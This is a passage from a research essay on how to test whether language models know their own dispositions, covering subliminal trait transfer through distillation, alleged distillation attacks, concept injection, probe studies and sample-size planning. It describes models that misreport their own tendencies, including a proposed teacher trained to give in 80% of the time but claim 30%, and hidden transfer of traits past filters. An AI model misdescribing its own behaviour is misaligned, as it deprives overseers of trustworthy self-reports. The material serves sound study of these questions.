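| Pythia | Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | Everything | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Starting weights, but not the collection of text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo | Collection of text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 |

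Transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. In the Pythia models, different starting weights made the effect much weaker but did not eliminate it, and the preference rose by 61 points in one run where the models shared neither starting weights nor a collection of text. In the OLMo models, sharing starting weights helped no more than sharing a collection of text. These were small models without instruction training, and the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after so much distillation that the student's language got worse. The original rule is therefore roughly right about how much usually transfers through sampled text.

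It is a poor guide to distillation on probabilities, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs in this setting. Much of this transfer wasn't hidden, because the biased teacher gave animal names higher probabilities even in text that never mentioned animals. When the researchers removed those names from a comparison based on the most likely words at each position, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one. Anyone who wants an independent control should therefore train it on text alone.

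Subliminal learning is also easy to miss, because a student that seems free of the teacher's traits under one prompt may still show them under another. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen with small adapters under its default instructions and asked for its favourite animal. At one adapter size, it mentioned wolves in 50% of replies with those instructions and 13% without them, compared with 9% before training. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues later found it in a small Pythia model trained that way.

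Filtering out self-descriptions is still useful because it removes the most direct route for passing them from teacher to student. But a filtered student that starts from the teacher's weights is not an independent control, and starting from different weights only makes independence more likely. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to block hidden transfer without knowing which trait to look for. The method assumes that the teacher expresses the trait consistently across tasks, which may not be true of a self-description that appears only when somebody asks for it. The tests also used only one model.

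Almost all these experiments concern simple preferences, so it is unknown whether a self-description such as "I give in too easily" can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

### Three students from each of two starts

A researcher could find out by training students on different parts of the teacher's output. It helps to give the teacher a false description of itself, because a student that reproduces that description has copied it. Suppose an ancestor gives in 50% of the time and says so. To make the teacher, the researcher trains one copy of the ancestor to give in 80% of the time but say 30%.

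The first student trains only on the teacher's task outputs, here conversations in which users dispute the teacher's answers, with all the teacher's remarks about itself removed. The second trains only on the teacher's self-reports, and the third trains on both. Each student has two versions, one starting from the ancestor's weights and the other from a seed variant of the ancestor that was trained separately from the beginning and has about the same habit.

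| Student trained on | Likely habit | Report if it copies the teacher's description | Report if it follows its own habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task outputs only | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| Self-reports only | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Both | 80% | 30% | 80% |

If the task-only students from both starting points report 80%, their reports match a new habit that nobody described to them, and shared weights weren't necessary. The reports may come from access to their own disposition or from inference based on the training conversations, which an outsider could also make. If they report 50%, the new habit has not affected their reports.

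The most worrying result for other studies would be if a task-only student output 30% when it started from the ancestor's weights but not when it started from the seed variant's. Nothing in the conversations supports that figure, so they must have transmitted the false description in a hidden way that depends on shared weights. If both versions output 30%, the researcher should first look for remarks that the filter missed.

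The self-report students should mostly answer 30%, but this is informative only on new questions, since they could simply have memorised the answers used in training. For instance, training could use general questions about how often the model gives in, and the test could ask whether it would give in on a particular question. If such a student answers 30% but still gives in 50% of the time, it is only repeating its training. If its actual rate also falls towards 30%, training on the description has changed its behaviour. It would be more surprising if the rate rose towards 80%, and did so only in students trained from the ancestor's weights, because the teacher's real habit would then have been passed on through statements that contradict it.

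In the students trained on both, the two influences compete. If a student gives in 80% of the time but says it does so 30% of the time, a taught description can override whatever access it has. If it says 80%, it has reported its actual behaviour despite being explicitly trained to say otherwise, which would be the experiment's best evidence for self-knowledge. A figure in between could mean that only some phrasings bring out the taught answer, so the researcher should look at each phrasing separately.

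Each student also needs a matched control, trained on the same kind of output from the unchanged ancestor, to show what the training does by itself. That makes twelve models for one set of data, and there should be several sets, because Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the teacher's data mattered much more than the seed used in training. The researcher should also check that the starting weights differ. Tang and colleagues found that the PolyPythia models released as differing only in their starting weights had not used different seeds for those weights, so Tang and colleagues had to train replacements.

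None of the studies named here ran this experiment. The closest, *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, looked at names in commercial models, where an outsider can't separate task outputs from self-reports or choose the starting weights.

### Unrelated models that may be students

Secret distillation can also weaken the simplest control, an unrelated model trained on records of the target's behaviour. Suppose the target predicts itself with 50% accuracy and a truly unrelated model reaches 35%. A model that had already learned from millions of the target's replies might reach 45%, which would shrink the target's advantage from 15 points to 5. A tie with this model would be weaker evidence against self-knowledge than a tie with an unrelated one, while an advantage for the target would be stronger evidence for self-knowledge, because the control had more information about the target.

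Such distillation seems to be common. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list in a joint advisory. The agencies named variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as sources, and alleged that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

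In July, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the distillation claims, and that some credited the model's own technical innovations.

Later evidence from writing style supports the allegation but doesn't prove it. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models to name the author of AI-written stories, news articles and opinion pieces. The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and by Z.AI's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Detectors often guess a famous name when they don't recognise a model, but one of them, Claude Fable 5.2, correctly attributed 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts to Moonshot. The detectors also found features of Claude's style, such as dry wit, far more often in K3 than in earlier Kimi models.

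A model can identify itself as one model and write like another. Kimi K2.5 said it was Claude while its prose was still recognisably Moonshot's, and K3 usually gives its own name but writes like Claude. A researcher who screens control models by asking them who they are could therefore reject the less contaminated model and keep the more contaminated one.

The problem extends beyond Chinese companies. Desai and colleagues cite Elon Musk's testimony that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and Anthropic notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. A large and a small model from one company may therefore be an unannounced distillation pair.

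Several comparisons with unrelated models used Alibaba's Qwen. The US advisory accuses Alibaba of distilling Claude and GPT models, not Llama, so it gives no direct reason to discard the ties between Qwen and Llama. Both could still have learned from the same third model, directly or through web text, and each would then have some information about the other's behavior.

A researcher can look for a link by comparing unusual answers. *Forty Questions* (2026) used forty one-word replies to identify which of 94 models had produced them, and was correct 92.5% of the time. This works because a model that departs from the usual answer tends to do so consistently. For example, when asked for the same kind of word, one model gives "petrichor" where most give "lavender". If a proposed control shares many of the target's unusual answers, it is probably not independent. Sharing few is weaker evidence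 that it is independent, since a student model might learn how its teacher handles disputes without learning its unusual word choices. A control whose developer has published the training data is safer, because the researcher can search that data for the target's outputs.

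## A second copy of the same model as the control

A second copy has the same weights as the target, so it shares every fact, habit and stock self-description the target learned in training, whereas a student model learns only part of what its teacher knows. The copy lacks only the activations from the target's current run.

A second copy of the same model is useless as a control for testing what the model knows about its dispositions. Suppose a researcher asks the target how often it gives in to users, and asks a copy the same question about the target. Both run the same computation, so their answers will match, apart from chance and any effect of the wording. They will match whether the models are reading their own states or reciting a learned description, so the comparison can't distinguish the two. A copy can be a useful control for questions about a current state. If something changes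 inside the target during one conversation, and the target reports the change but the copy can't, a lasting trait doesn't explain the difference, because the copy has the same traits.

### What a copy can fail to know

A model's activations depend only on its weights and the text it is processing. Comșa and Shanahan point out that any model can take over another's conversation history and continue as if it had been in that conversation. If the second model has the same weights and reads the whole conversation, it will also compute the same activations, apart from tiny numerical differences, so it is not an outsider.

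A researcher can give the copy less information than the target by withholding some of the text, but this gives the target a trivial advantage. If only the target's instructions contain a secret word, the target can name the word just because it has read it. Alternatively, the researcher can show the copy all the text and alter the target's activations directly.

| Text the copy sees | Target's activations | What an advantage for the target would mean |
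|---|---|---|
| Part of it | Unaltered | Perhaps only that the target had read more |
| All of it | Unaltered | Probably a flaw in the test, since the copy can recompute the same activations |
| All of it | Altered by the researcher | The alteration affected the target's report |

Much of the early evidence for introspection came from runs in which nobody had altered the activations.

### Guessing the temperature from a sentence

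At each step, a language model computes a score for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one. The sampling temperature sets how random the pick is. At zero, the procedure always picks the highest-scoring token, while at high temperatures it often picks unlikely ones, which makes the text more erratic.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its own temperature, and it usually replied that it didn't have one. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called the sentence simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote of "relentless hordes" that stampeded "for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "HIGH". The temperature had affected the answer by shaping the sentence,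 so Comșa and Shanahan counted this as introspection under their lightweight definition. They offered the examples to clarify a concept and did not measure how often the model was right.

Song and colleagues tested two GPT and two Gemini models at 21 temperatures between 0 and 2. They asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence, or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). All four models nearly always said the temperature was "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one. Three of them also answered "HIGH" more often for the imaginary animals than for elephants. The models seem to have judged how odd the sentence was, and a request for something crazy makes a sentence odd even at a low temperature.

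A second experiment introduced the copy. Song and colleagues kept the sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5, so that guessing would be right about half the time, and compared three kinds of judge:

1. the model that had just written the sentence
2. a copy of that model, which saw the sentence and a description of the request
3. the other models, which saw the same information as the copy

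Neither the writers nor the outside judges did better than chance. The writers and the copies had no advantage over the other models.

This tie is weak evidence about access to internal states in general, because temperature is a poor test of it. Temperature acts on the scores after the network has computed them, so it can affect the activations only through the tokens it selects, and the copy reads those tokens too. A model could in principle compare each token with the one it would have preferred, which would give the writer and its copy an advantage over other models, but the results show no sign of this. The comparison was also imperfectly matched, because the writers judged at the temperature under test, whereas the copies judged at a temperature of zero and did not know that the sentence was their own model's.

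### When the text gives the answer away

Other researchers asked models about quantities that are certainly inside them. In a task designed by Li Ji-An and colleagues, a model first reads sentences about everyday actions, such as telling a crying baby "I loved her" or "I hated her". The researchers train a probe, which is a simple classifier, on the model's activations to separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. They then label each sentence by where its activations fall along the probe's direction. In a fresh run, the model sees some labelled sentences and predicts the labels of new ones. It does this fairly well, and Ji-An and colleagues took this as evidence that it can monitor its own activations.

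A second copy can't test this claim, because it would compute the same activations from the same sentences and get the same score as the target. To find out whether the model was using its activations or just the meaning of the sentences, Singh and colleagues instead shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, so that the probe learned an arbitrary direction. The new labels no longer matched anything obvious in the text, but a model that could read its activations might still have predicted them. Accuracy fell from well above chance to about what a model would get by always choosing the more common label.

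In another version of the task, the labels came from the direction along which the activations varied most. On this test, among others, classifiers that saw only the input words' numerical codes matched or beat the model when given the same number of examples.

Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in a study of conflicting beliefs by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. In that study, a model that has learned, for example, that Paris is the capital of France reads a claim that the capital is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used the model's activations to measure how strongly it favoured each answer, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. Singh and colleagues gave their classifiers only the codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome".

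| Model | Strength being predicted | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | True answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama-3-70B | False answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma-3-27B | True answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-27B | False answer | 42% | 50% |

The classifiers could learn from up to 450 examples, while the models had 30 in their prompts, so the table doesn't show which learns better. But the names alone evidently contain enough information for the classifiers to match the models. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because models treat well-known and obscure names differently.

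These results remove the evidence for access, but they do not show that access is absent. A model might be able to report on directions it ordinarily uses, yet be unable to learn an arbitrary one from a few dozen examples.

### Neurofeedback with a fixed sentence

If a model could change its activations while writing exactly the same words, the meaning of those words couldn't explain the change. People do something similar in neurofeedback experiments. A volunteer watches a circle that grows as their brain activity gets closer to a pattern the experimenter chose, and learns to enlarge the circle without knowing the pattern.

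Aoki and colleagues turned this into a game for language models. The model repeats one sentence on every turn while a probe converts its activations into a score from 0 to 100, for example for how positively it represents the sentence. The model receives only the score and has 50 turns to try to raise it. The researchers also ask it whether the sentence is positive or negative, to see whether its reports shift too.

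A reader of the transcript sees a repeated sentence and a list of numbers, with no explanation of what the numbers measure. Aoki and colleagues use this argument to rule out an outside observer, but they did not test one. Their experimental controls were reversed scores, which reward negativity instead of positivity, and random scores.

A model that controlled its state would become more positive under the normal scores and more negative under the reversed ones. But in the middle layer of the four models, the sentiment readings drifted upwards under normal, reversed and random scores alike. Across all the models, layers and types of sentence, Aoki and colleagues made 120 comparisons between normal and reversed scoring and found a significant difference in the expected direction in 45, of which 24 involved sentiment. Every effect was small, below 0.5 on the standard scales of effect size.

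Some of those 45 results may also have a simpler explanation. A high score is good news, so reading "Score: 80" might make the activations more positive than reading "Score: 20", even if the model isn't trying to control them. The feedback is part of the text, so a copy that read the same transcript would have the same activations.

The experiment tests whether a model can control a state, which may be harder than reporting it. People can feel that their heart is racing without being able to slow it down. So Aoki and colleagues treat success as evidence of privileged access, but don't treat failure as evidence against it.

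### Concepts that only one copy contains

Concept injection puts something into the target that a copy can't recompute from the text. Jack Lindsey describes the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*:

1. Record a model's activations when a user asks it to talk about a particular word, such as "bread".
2. Subtract its average activations for other words, which leaves a vector that represents bread.
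3. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its mind, and ask whether it detects one.
4. On some trials, add the vector to the activations while the model answers.

The natural control is a copy that receives the same prompt without the injection. In 100 trials of this kind, none of the production Claude models falsely reported an injected thought. With the injection at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It reported the thought before it had written anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text.

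A copy that had to say which trials contained an injection could only guess. If half the trials contained one, the copy would be right 50% of the time. Opus 4.1 would be right on all the trials without an injection and a fifth of those with one, or 60% overall. Its self-advantage over the copy would be 10 percentage points.

An injected vector might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while the model answered unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers.

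The main dispute is over what the model detects. Singh and colleagues accept that success requires privileged access, since the prompt is the same with and without the injection. But they suspect that the model only registers that something is unusual, without representing it as a change to its own activations. They added trials with no injection whose prompts contained lines such as "You can't stop thinking about" a certain thing. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had done well on the original test, often classified these trials as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered "prompt manipulation" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey had used.

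Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that models can detect an anomaly but can't identify the concept. Opus 4.1's correct answers don't settle this, because injecting a vector for bread also makes a model more likely to say "bread" once it has started to name something. Either way, an uninjected copy has nothing unusual to detect, so neither general text nor any trait stored in the weights can explain the successful trials.

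### An altered model and its unaltered copy

Lindsey's control runs answered questions about themselves. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, also used a copy as an observer of the altered model. The study covers eight open models with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters. While a model processed an ordinary benchmark question, Ferrara altered one part of its computation, for instance by scaling or replacing the activations at one layer, and asked whether anything had changed. There were three controls:

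- sham runs, in which nothing was altered
- runs with a random alteration, to check whether the model noticed the particular change or just any disturbance
- an unaltered copy, which saw only the visible text and answered the same questions about the other model

Ferrara found no ability to report the alterations. The most precise result comes from 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs with two 7-billion-parameter models. Using the model's reports to pick the altered run in each pair, and guessing when the reports were the same, would give the right answer 50.07% of the time. In the comparison of all eight models, Qwen2.5-7B always said nothing had changed. Mistral-7B said something had changed in 95% of altered runs, but also in about 90% of sham runs.

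The models' activations did contain information about the alteration. A probe distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75% in Mistral. After fine-tuning on this kind of alteration, Qwen correctly classified all 100 altered and 100 sham runs. Even before fine-tuning, Qwen's average stated confidence that nothing had changed was lower in altered runs (0.62) than in sham runs (0.86).

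The copies show how a comparison can mislead. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3.1-8B's reports of a change averaged 0.50 higher than its copy's, and Phi-4's averaged about 0.30 higher. These differences look like self-advantages, but neither model could tell altered runs from sham runs, so the alteration can't explain them. The wording might, because the altered model answered a question about itself while the copy answered one in the third person. Subtracting the sham runs removes any constant effect of this kind:

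(target on altered runs − target on sham runs) − (copy on altered runs − copy on sham runs)

In the main experiment, Ferrara asked the question before the model had produced any output. The copy therefore saw the same text whether or not the run was altered, so its bracket should be zero apart from noise, and the sham runs provide all of the control. The copy becomes useful once the altered model has written something, because its bracket then measures how much the output reveals about the alteration.

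Ferrara's result doesn't contradict Lindsey's, because Opus 4.1 is far more capable than the models Ferrara tested, and the concepts Lindsey injected had a meaning that Ferrara's alterations mostly lacked. Lindsey found that random vectors had to be much stronger before the model detected them, and even then it detected them in only 9 of 100 trials. Ferrara's precise estimate also covers only two models, while the comparison of all eight had 508 usable pairs in total. Ferrara's evidence against untrained self-report is still strong for small open models and changes without a clear meaning.

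Training a model to report its internal states doesn't automatically make the reports depend on those states. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* describes models fine-tuned to report quantities such as the activation of a single neuron. Their reports matched the natural values well, but when researchers replaced the value during a run, the reports often didn't reflect the change, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had apparently learned to estimate the activation from other signals in the network that normally correlate with it. An unaltered copy with the same fine-tuning could make the same estimate, so a report that doesn't reflect the replacement is no evidence that the altered model knows something the copy doesn't. When the training included replaced values, the reports followed the replacements much better.

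### Self-simulation

A copy can simulate the target as well as the target can simulate itself. If Binder and colleagues had included a second copy of the trained Llama in their experiment, it could have predicted Llama's replies as well as Llama did. A tie would not have undermined the finding that Llama predicted itself better than GPT-4o could, but it would have shown that Llama's advantage came from its weights and not from anything about its current run.

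A fresh copy can even be the better source, because the target may be unable to disregard something in its context. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. The target received a version that mentioned the person's race and gender, and a fresh copy received a version without them. The fresh copy's answer was the ground truth for what the model would have decided without that information.

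Christian and Mazor compared the two answers in log odds, where 0 means that yes and no are equally likely. The table gives the average distance between the target's answer and the copy's.

| Instruction to the target | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer from a version with them removed, and imagine you never saw the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

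Asking the models to answer as if they didn't have the information moved their answers further from those of the uninformed copy. For Qwen, the odds of a yes differed from the copy's by a factor of about 4 without any instruction and by a factor of more than 200 with it. Part of this was a general shift towards yes. The instructions did reduce some of the differences between demographic groups, but a fairer answer is not necessarily the one the model would have given without the information.

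Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool that sent a question to a fresh copy and returned its answer. The models could do better by using it, but when they had to answer as if they didn't know the person's race and gender, GPT-4.1 used it in 35% of cases and Qwen in 8%. Researchers should therefore run the hypothetical situation in a fresh copy wherever possible instead of asking the target to imagine it.

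Self-simulation can't replace access to the past, however. If a model says what it was about to do a moment ago, it could be working this out again from the text, as a copy could, or drawing on its earlier activations. Lindsey separated these possibilities by asking the model to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, then writing an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply. When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually answered that it was an accident.

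Lindsey then repeated the test with the vector for bread injected into the activations *before* the forced reply. Opus 4.1 became more likely to claim that it had meant to say "bread", and sometimes invented a reason. The injection should have made no difference if the model were relying only on the text. Injecting the vector later, while the model read the question about its intention, had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to have based its answer at least partly on its earlier activations.

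An uninjected copy that read the same conversation would usually have disowned the word. The target's answer depended on a state the copy was never in, which is the kind of difference this control can reveal. But Lindsey had chosen the word, so the copy's answer would have been the correct one.

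## Choosing the questions, sizing the study and reading the result

A second copy shares all of the target's lasting traits, so no question about those traits can separate the two. Other controls have a milder form of the same problem. A closer sibling controls for more of the target's training but behaves differently from the target on fewer questions. A sibling that behaves as the target does on 98% of the questions can describe the target almost perfectly by describing itself. An unrelated model might differ from the target on 25% of the questions. That gives the target much more room to describe itself better than the control can, but its lead could then come from traits it shares with its model family rather than from self-knowledge.

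### An advantage that agreement had hidden

Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, show how much the choice of questions can change the result. They asked whether a model's activations contain private information about whether it is going to answer correctly. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B took turns as the target and as the outsider, on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. For each target, the researchers proceeded in four steps:

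1. They recorded which questions the target answered correctly.
2. They recorded the target's activations at the last token of each question, before it answered.
3. They trained a probe on those activations to predict whether the target would be right.
4. They trained another probe to predict the same thing, the *target's* success, from a different model's activations on the same questions.

The models did not report anything themselves. The experiment tests whether the information exists inside the target, which is necessary for an accurate self-report but doesn't guarantee one.

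The researchers scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that the target got right than to one that the target got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. Across all the questions, the target's own activations gave no advantage in mathematics, and on factual questions they gave one for only one of the three targets, Gemma. But Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models, so Gemma probably just represents questions better.

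Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding evidence of self-knowledge. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A probe that predicts from Llama's activations whether Llama will be right is therefore usually right about Qwen too.

They then scored the same probes only on disagreement items, the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. About 1,600 to 2,300 of the 10,000 TriviaQA questions were disagreement items, depending on the pair of models. On these items, the target's own activations now gave better predictions for every target on all three factual sets, but they still gave no advantage in mathematics.

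The paper reports a factual advantage of about 5%. This seems to be the share of the gap between the outside probe's score and a perfect score that the target's own probe closed, not five points of accuracy. In a version of the analysis that added a larger Qwen model as a competitor, the advantage for the three original targets was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUC when averaged over layers, and between 0.03 and 0.08 at the best layer. Gemma's 0.034 on TriviaQA was 6.8% of the gap. This implies that the best outside probe scored about 0.50, which is chance, and that Gemma's own probe was only slightly better at about 0.53.

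The factual advantage was absent in the early layers, appeared around layers 10 to 15 and grew in later layers. Ashuach and colleagues think it arises because each model retrieves facts from its own memory, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on its structure, which any similar model can detect.

### Why the probes were not retrained

The researchers trained the probes on all kinds of questions but scored them only on disagreement items. On those items, the target model is right exactly when the other model is wrong. If the researchers had trained only on these items, a probe on Llama's activations could have learned to detect when Llama would fail and then predict that Qwen would succeed, without any information about Qwen.

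This avoids one bias but creates another. Across all the questions, Llama's success predicts Qwen's, and a probe on Llama's activations learns to rely on that. On the disagreement items, Llama's success always means that Qwen fails, so the probe can do worse than chance. Qwen's own probe could then do better even if Qwen's activations contained no information specific to Qwen, provided that Llama's contained information specific to Llama. For a single pair, the advantage therefore shows only that at least one of the two models has information specific to itself. The advantage appeared in every pairing of the three models, so by this reasoning at least two of them have such information.

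Disagreement items may also be borderline, near the edge of what the models know. All the probes did much worse on them, and such questions might favour the target's own probe for reasons unrelated to private knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues reply that difficulty alone should hurt all the probes about equally, whereas the outside probes lost much more. But the outside probes would have lost more anyway, because their usual rule fails on these items, so the reply doesn't rule out this worry. A better check would be to reword each question several times and keep only those that one model consistently gets right and the other consistently gets wrong. The outside probes also came from models unrelated to the target, and a probe on a seed variant might have done as well as the target's own.

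### Real and accidental disagreements

In that experiment each model always chose its most likely next token, so every question had one fixed answer. Most behaviour varies between runs, so two models can differ on a question by chance. Suppose that a target and its sibling consistently behave differently on 100 of 2,000 questions, and that on another 200 questions, each model gives in at random half the time. In a single run they will also differ on about 100 of those 200. The researcher will then find about 200 disagreements, half of them due to chance, which no self-report could predict. A target whose self-reports match its own behaviour on 70% of the consistent disagreements and 50% of the chance ones will score only 60%.

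Self-reports vary between runs as well. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 50 models. When the same item appeared twice with an identical prompt, the two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of cases and correlated at only 0.55. Averages over 35 repeated items were much more stable, with a correlation of 0.915.

To avoid selecting items because of chance results, the researcher can choose the items on one set of runs and score them on another. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) did this for a questionnaire. It selected items on half of the runs and recalculated the scales' reliability on the other half, and the reliability barely changed.

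A strict threshold also helps exclude questions on which the siblings differ only by chance. *Would this change your answer?* ran each version of a prompt 30 times for its test questions. It counted an edit as having an effect if the behaviour became at least 50 percentage points more or less common, counted it as having none if the change was at most 15 points, and left out edits in between. A researcher with two siblings could keep a question only if one model gives in on at least 24 of 30 runs and the other on at most 6. Two models that both gave in at random half the time would pass this filter on about one question in a million.

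The disagreement items should also be balanced between those where the target gives in and those where the sibling does. If the target gives in on 160 of 200 items and the sibling on the other 40, a target that always answers "I would give in" will predict its own behavior correctly 80% of the time without using any information about the individual questions. Using equal numbers of both kinds, or averaging the scores for the two kinds, lowers that score to 50%.

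Finding enough items mostly means screening a large pool for disagreements between the siblings, which requires observing the models' behaviour but no self-reports. Arbitrary choices, such as which animal to name, produce more disagreements than questions with a correct answer. Filtering for disagreement across all models is not enough. Song, Hu and Mahowald kept the sentence pairs on which at least 5% of all their models disagreed, but a particular model and its seed variant may agree on nearly all of those. If natural disagreements are too rare, the researcher can create some by fine-tuning the siblings in different directions.

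### How many questions are enough?

Suppose a study has 2,000 yes-or-no questions, and the target and its sibling behave alike on 90% of them. On each of the other 200, the disagreement items, the target's self-report matches either its own behaviour or the sibling's. If these items are balanced, a target with no information specific to itself should match its own behaviour about half the time. If it does so on 120 of the 200, or 60%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 67%. Chance alone would produce such a large imbalance less than 1% of the time.

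With 98% agreement, only 40 items remain. If the model sides with itself on 24 of them, the rate is also 60%, but the interval now runs from about 45% to 74%, and chance would produce an imbalance this large more than a quarter of the time.

| Agreement between the models | Disagreement items in 2,000 questions | Interval if the target sides with itself on 60% | Overall advantage | Questions needed for 200 disagreement items |
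|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 55–65% | 4 points | 1,000 |
| 90% | 200 | 53–67% | 2 points | 2,000 |
| 95% | 100 | 50–69% | 1 point | 4,000 |
| 98% | 40 | 45–74% | 0.4 points | 10,000 |

These are Wilson intervals, which remain fairly accurate for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that the more common intervals, based on the normal distribution, are inadequate for small tests.

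The fourth column gives the effect over the whole study, which is small. If the models agree on 90% of questions and the target's self-reports are correct on 60% of the rest, the advantage is 10% × (60% − 40%), or 2 percentage points. If the self-reports are also correct on 1,440 of the 1,800 questions where the models behave alike, they match the target's behaviour on 1,560 questions (78%) and the sibling's on 1,520 (76%). Predicting the target from its self-reports, instead of from equally accurate reports about the sibling, would give only two more correct predictions per 100 questions.

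McNemar's test, the standard method for paired results, depends only on the items where the two results differ, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains. The 1,800 questions where the results agree therefore don't affect it. A researcher who instead treated 78% and 76% as results from two separate samples would wrongly conclude that the difference could easily be chance.

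Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for planning such a study. For an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage at the usual 5% threshold, it comes to

questions needed = 7.85 × (share of disagreement items − advantage²) / advantage²

With a 10% disagreement share and an advantage of 0.02, a study needs about 1,950 questions, so the study with 2,000 is just large enough. With only 40 disagreement items, a target that truly sides with itself 60% of the time would produce a significant result in only about one study in five.

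Kotawala found that several popular calculators are easy to misuse for paired comparisons. Each gives the sample size for two unpaired groups, and a user who then applies the textbook correction for pairing ends up with half the questions they need.

Similar questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. In the top ten of a public ranking of language models, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbours were too small for the test to resolve reliably. That rose to 6 of the 9 when Kotawala accounted for the tendency of questions on the same subject to go right or wrong together. Two hundred disagreement items built from five templates may provide little more information than a few dozen varied ones.

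Small studies can get the direction of an effect wrong. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, compared ways of choosing which frames of a video to show a model. On all 900 questions, one method beat evenly spaced frames by 1.2 points, which was not significant. When Lin repeatedly drew 200 questions at random, the effect changed sign in 35.8% of the draws. A self-advantage of 2 points is hardly larger than that 1.2-point difference.

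Running each question several times can reduce noise with less effort than writing more questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise due to a model's varying answers from noise due to the choice of questions, and finds that the varying answers usually contribute more in paired comparisons. On a programming test with 164 problems, two models had to differ by about 8 points for a paired comparison to be significant. Averaging over repeated answers reduced this to between 2 and 4 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides a formula for predicting the benefit of repeated answers. Repetition doesn't create new disagreement items, though, so a study with only 40 of them would still be too small.

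### The procedure, in order

1. Fix the claim and its ground truth. "I give in too easily" is too vague to score, but "I would drop this answer if a user disputed it" can be right or wrong. The ground truth should come from behaviour or from a known change to the model, and if another model judges the behaviour, it should be neither the target nor the sibling.

2. Measure repeat reliability. Run every question many times, with different wordings, for both the behaviour and the self-report. As with twins, a difference between two close siblings is much less reliable than either measurement alone, so an acceptable figure for one model may not be good enough for the comparison.

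3. Choose controls according to the explanations they can rule out. An unrelated model trained on the target's record tests whether public facts are enough, a seed variant adds the shared recipe and data, and a fine-tuned sibling adds the shared weights. Two baselines cost almost nothing: a rule that always gives the most common answer, and an input-only classifier like those of Singh and colleagues. If either does as well as the target, there is no need to run any siblings.

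4. Equalise the prompts, training data and compute. Every model should know which model a question is about, see the same examples, train for the same number of steps and have the same room for written reasoning. The researcher should then check that each model actually received what the plan says it did. Lin found that one condition meant to add transcripts of the soundtrack had added no text at all for two of the sets of videos, so an apparent gain of 4.7 points could not be credited to the transcripts.

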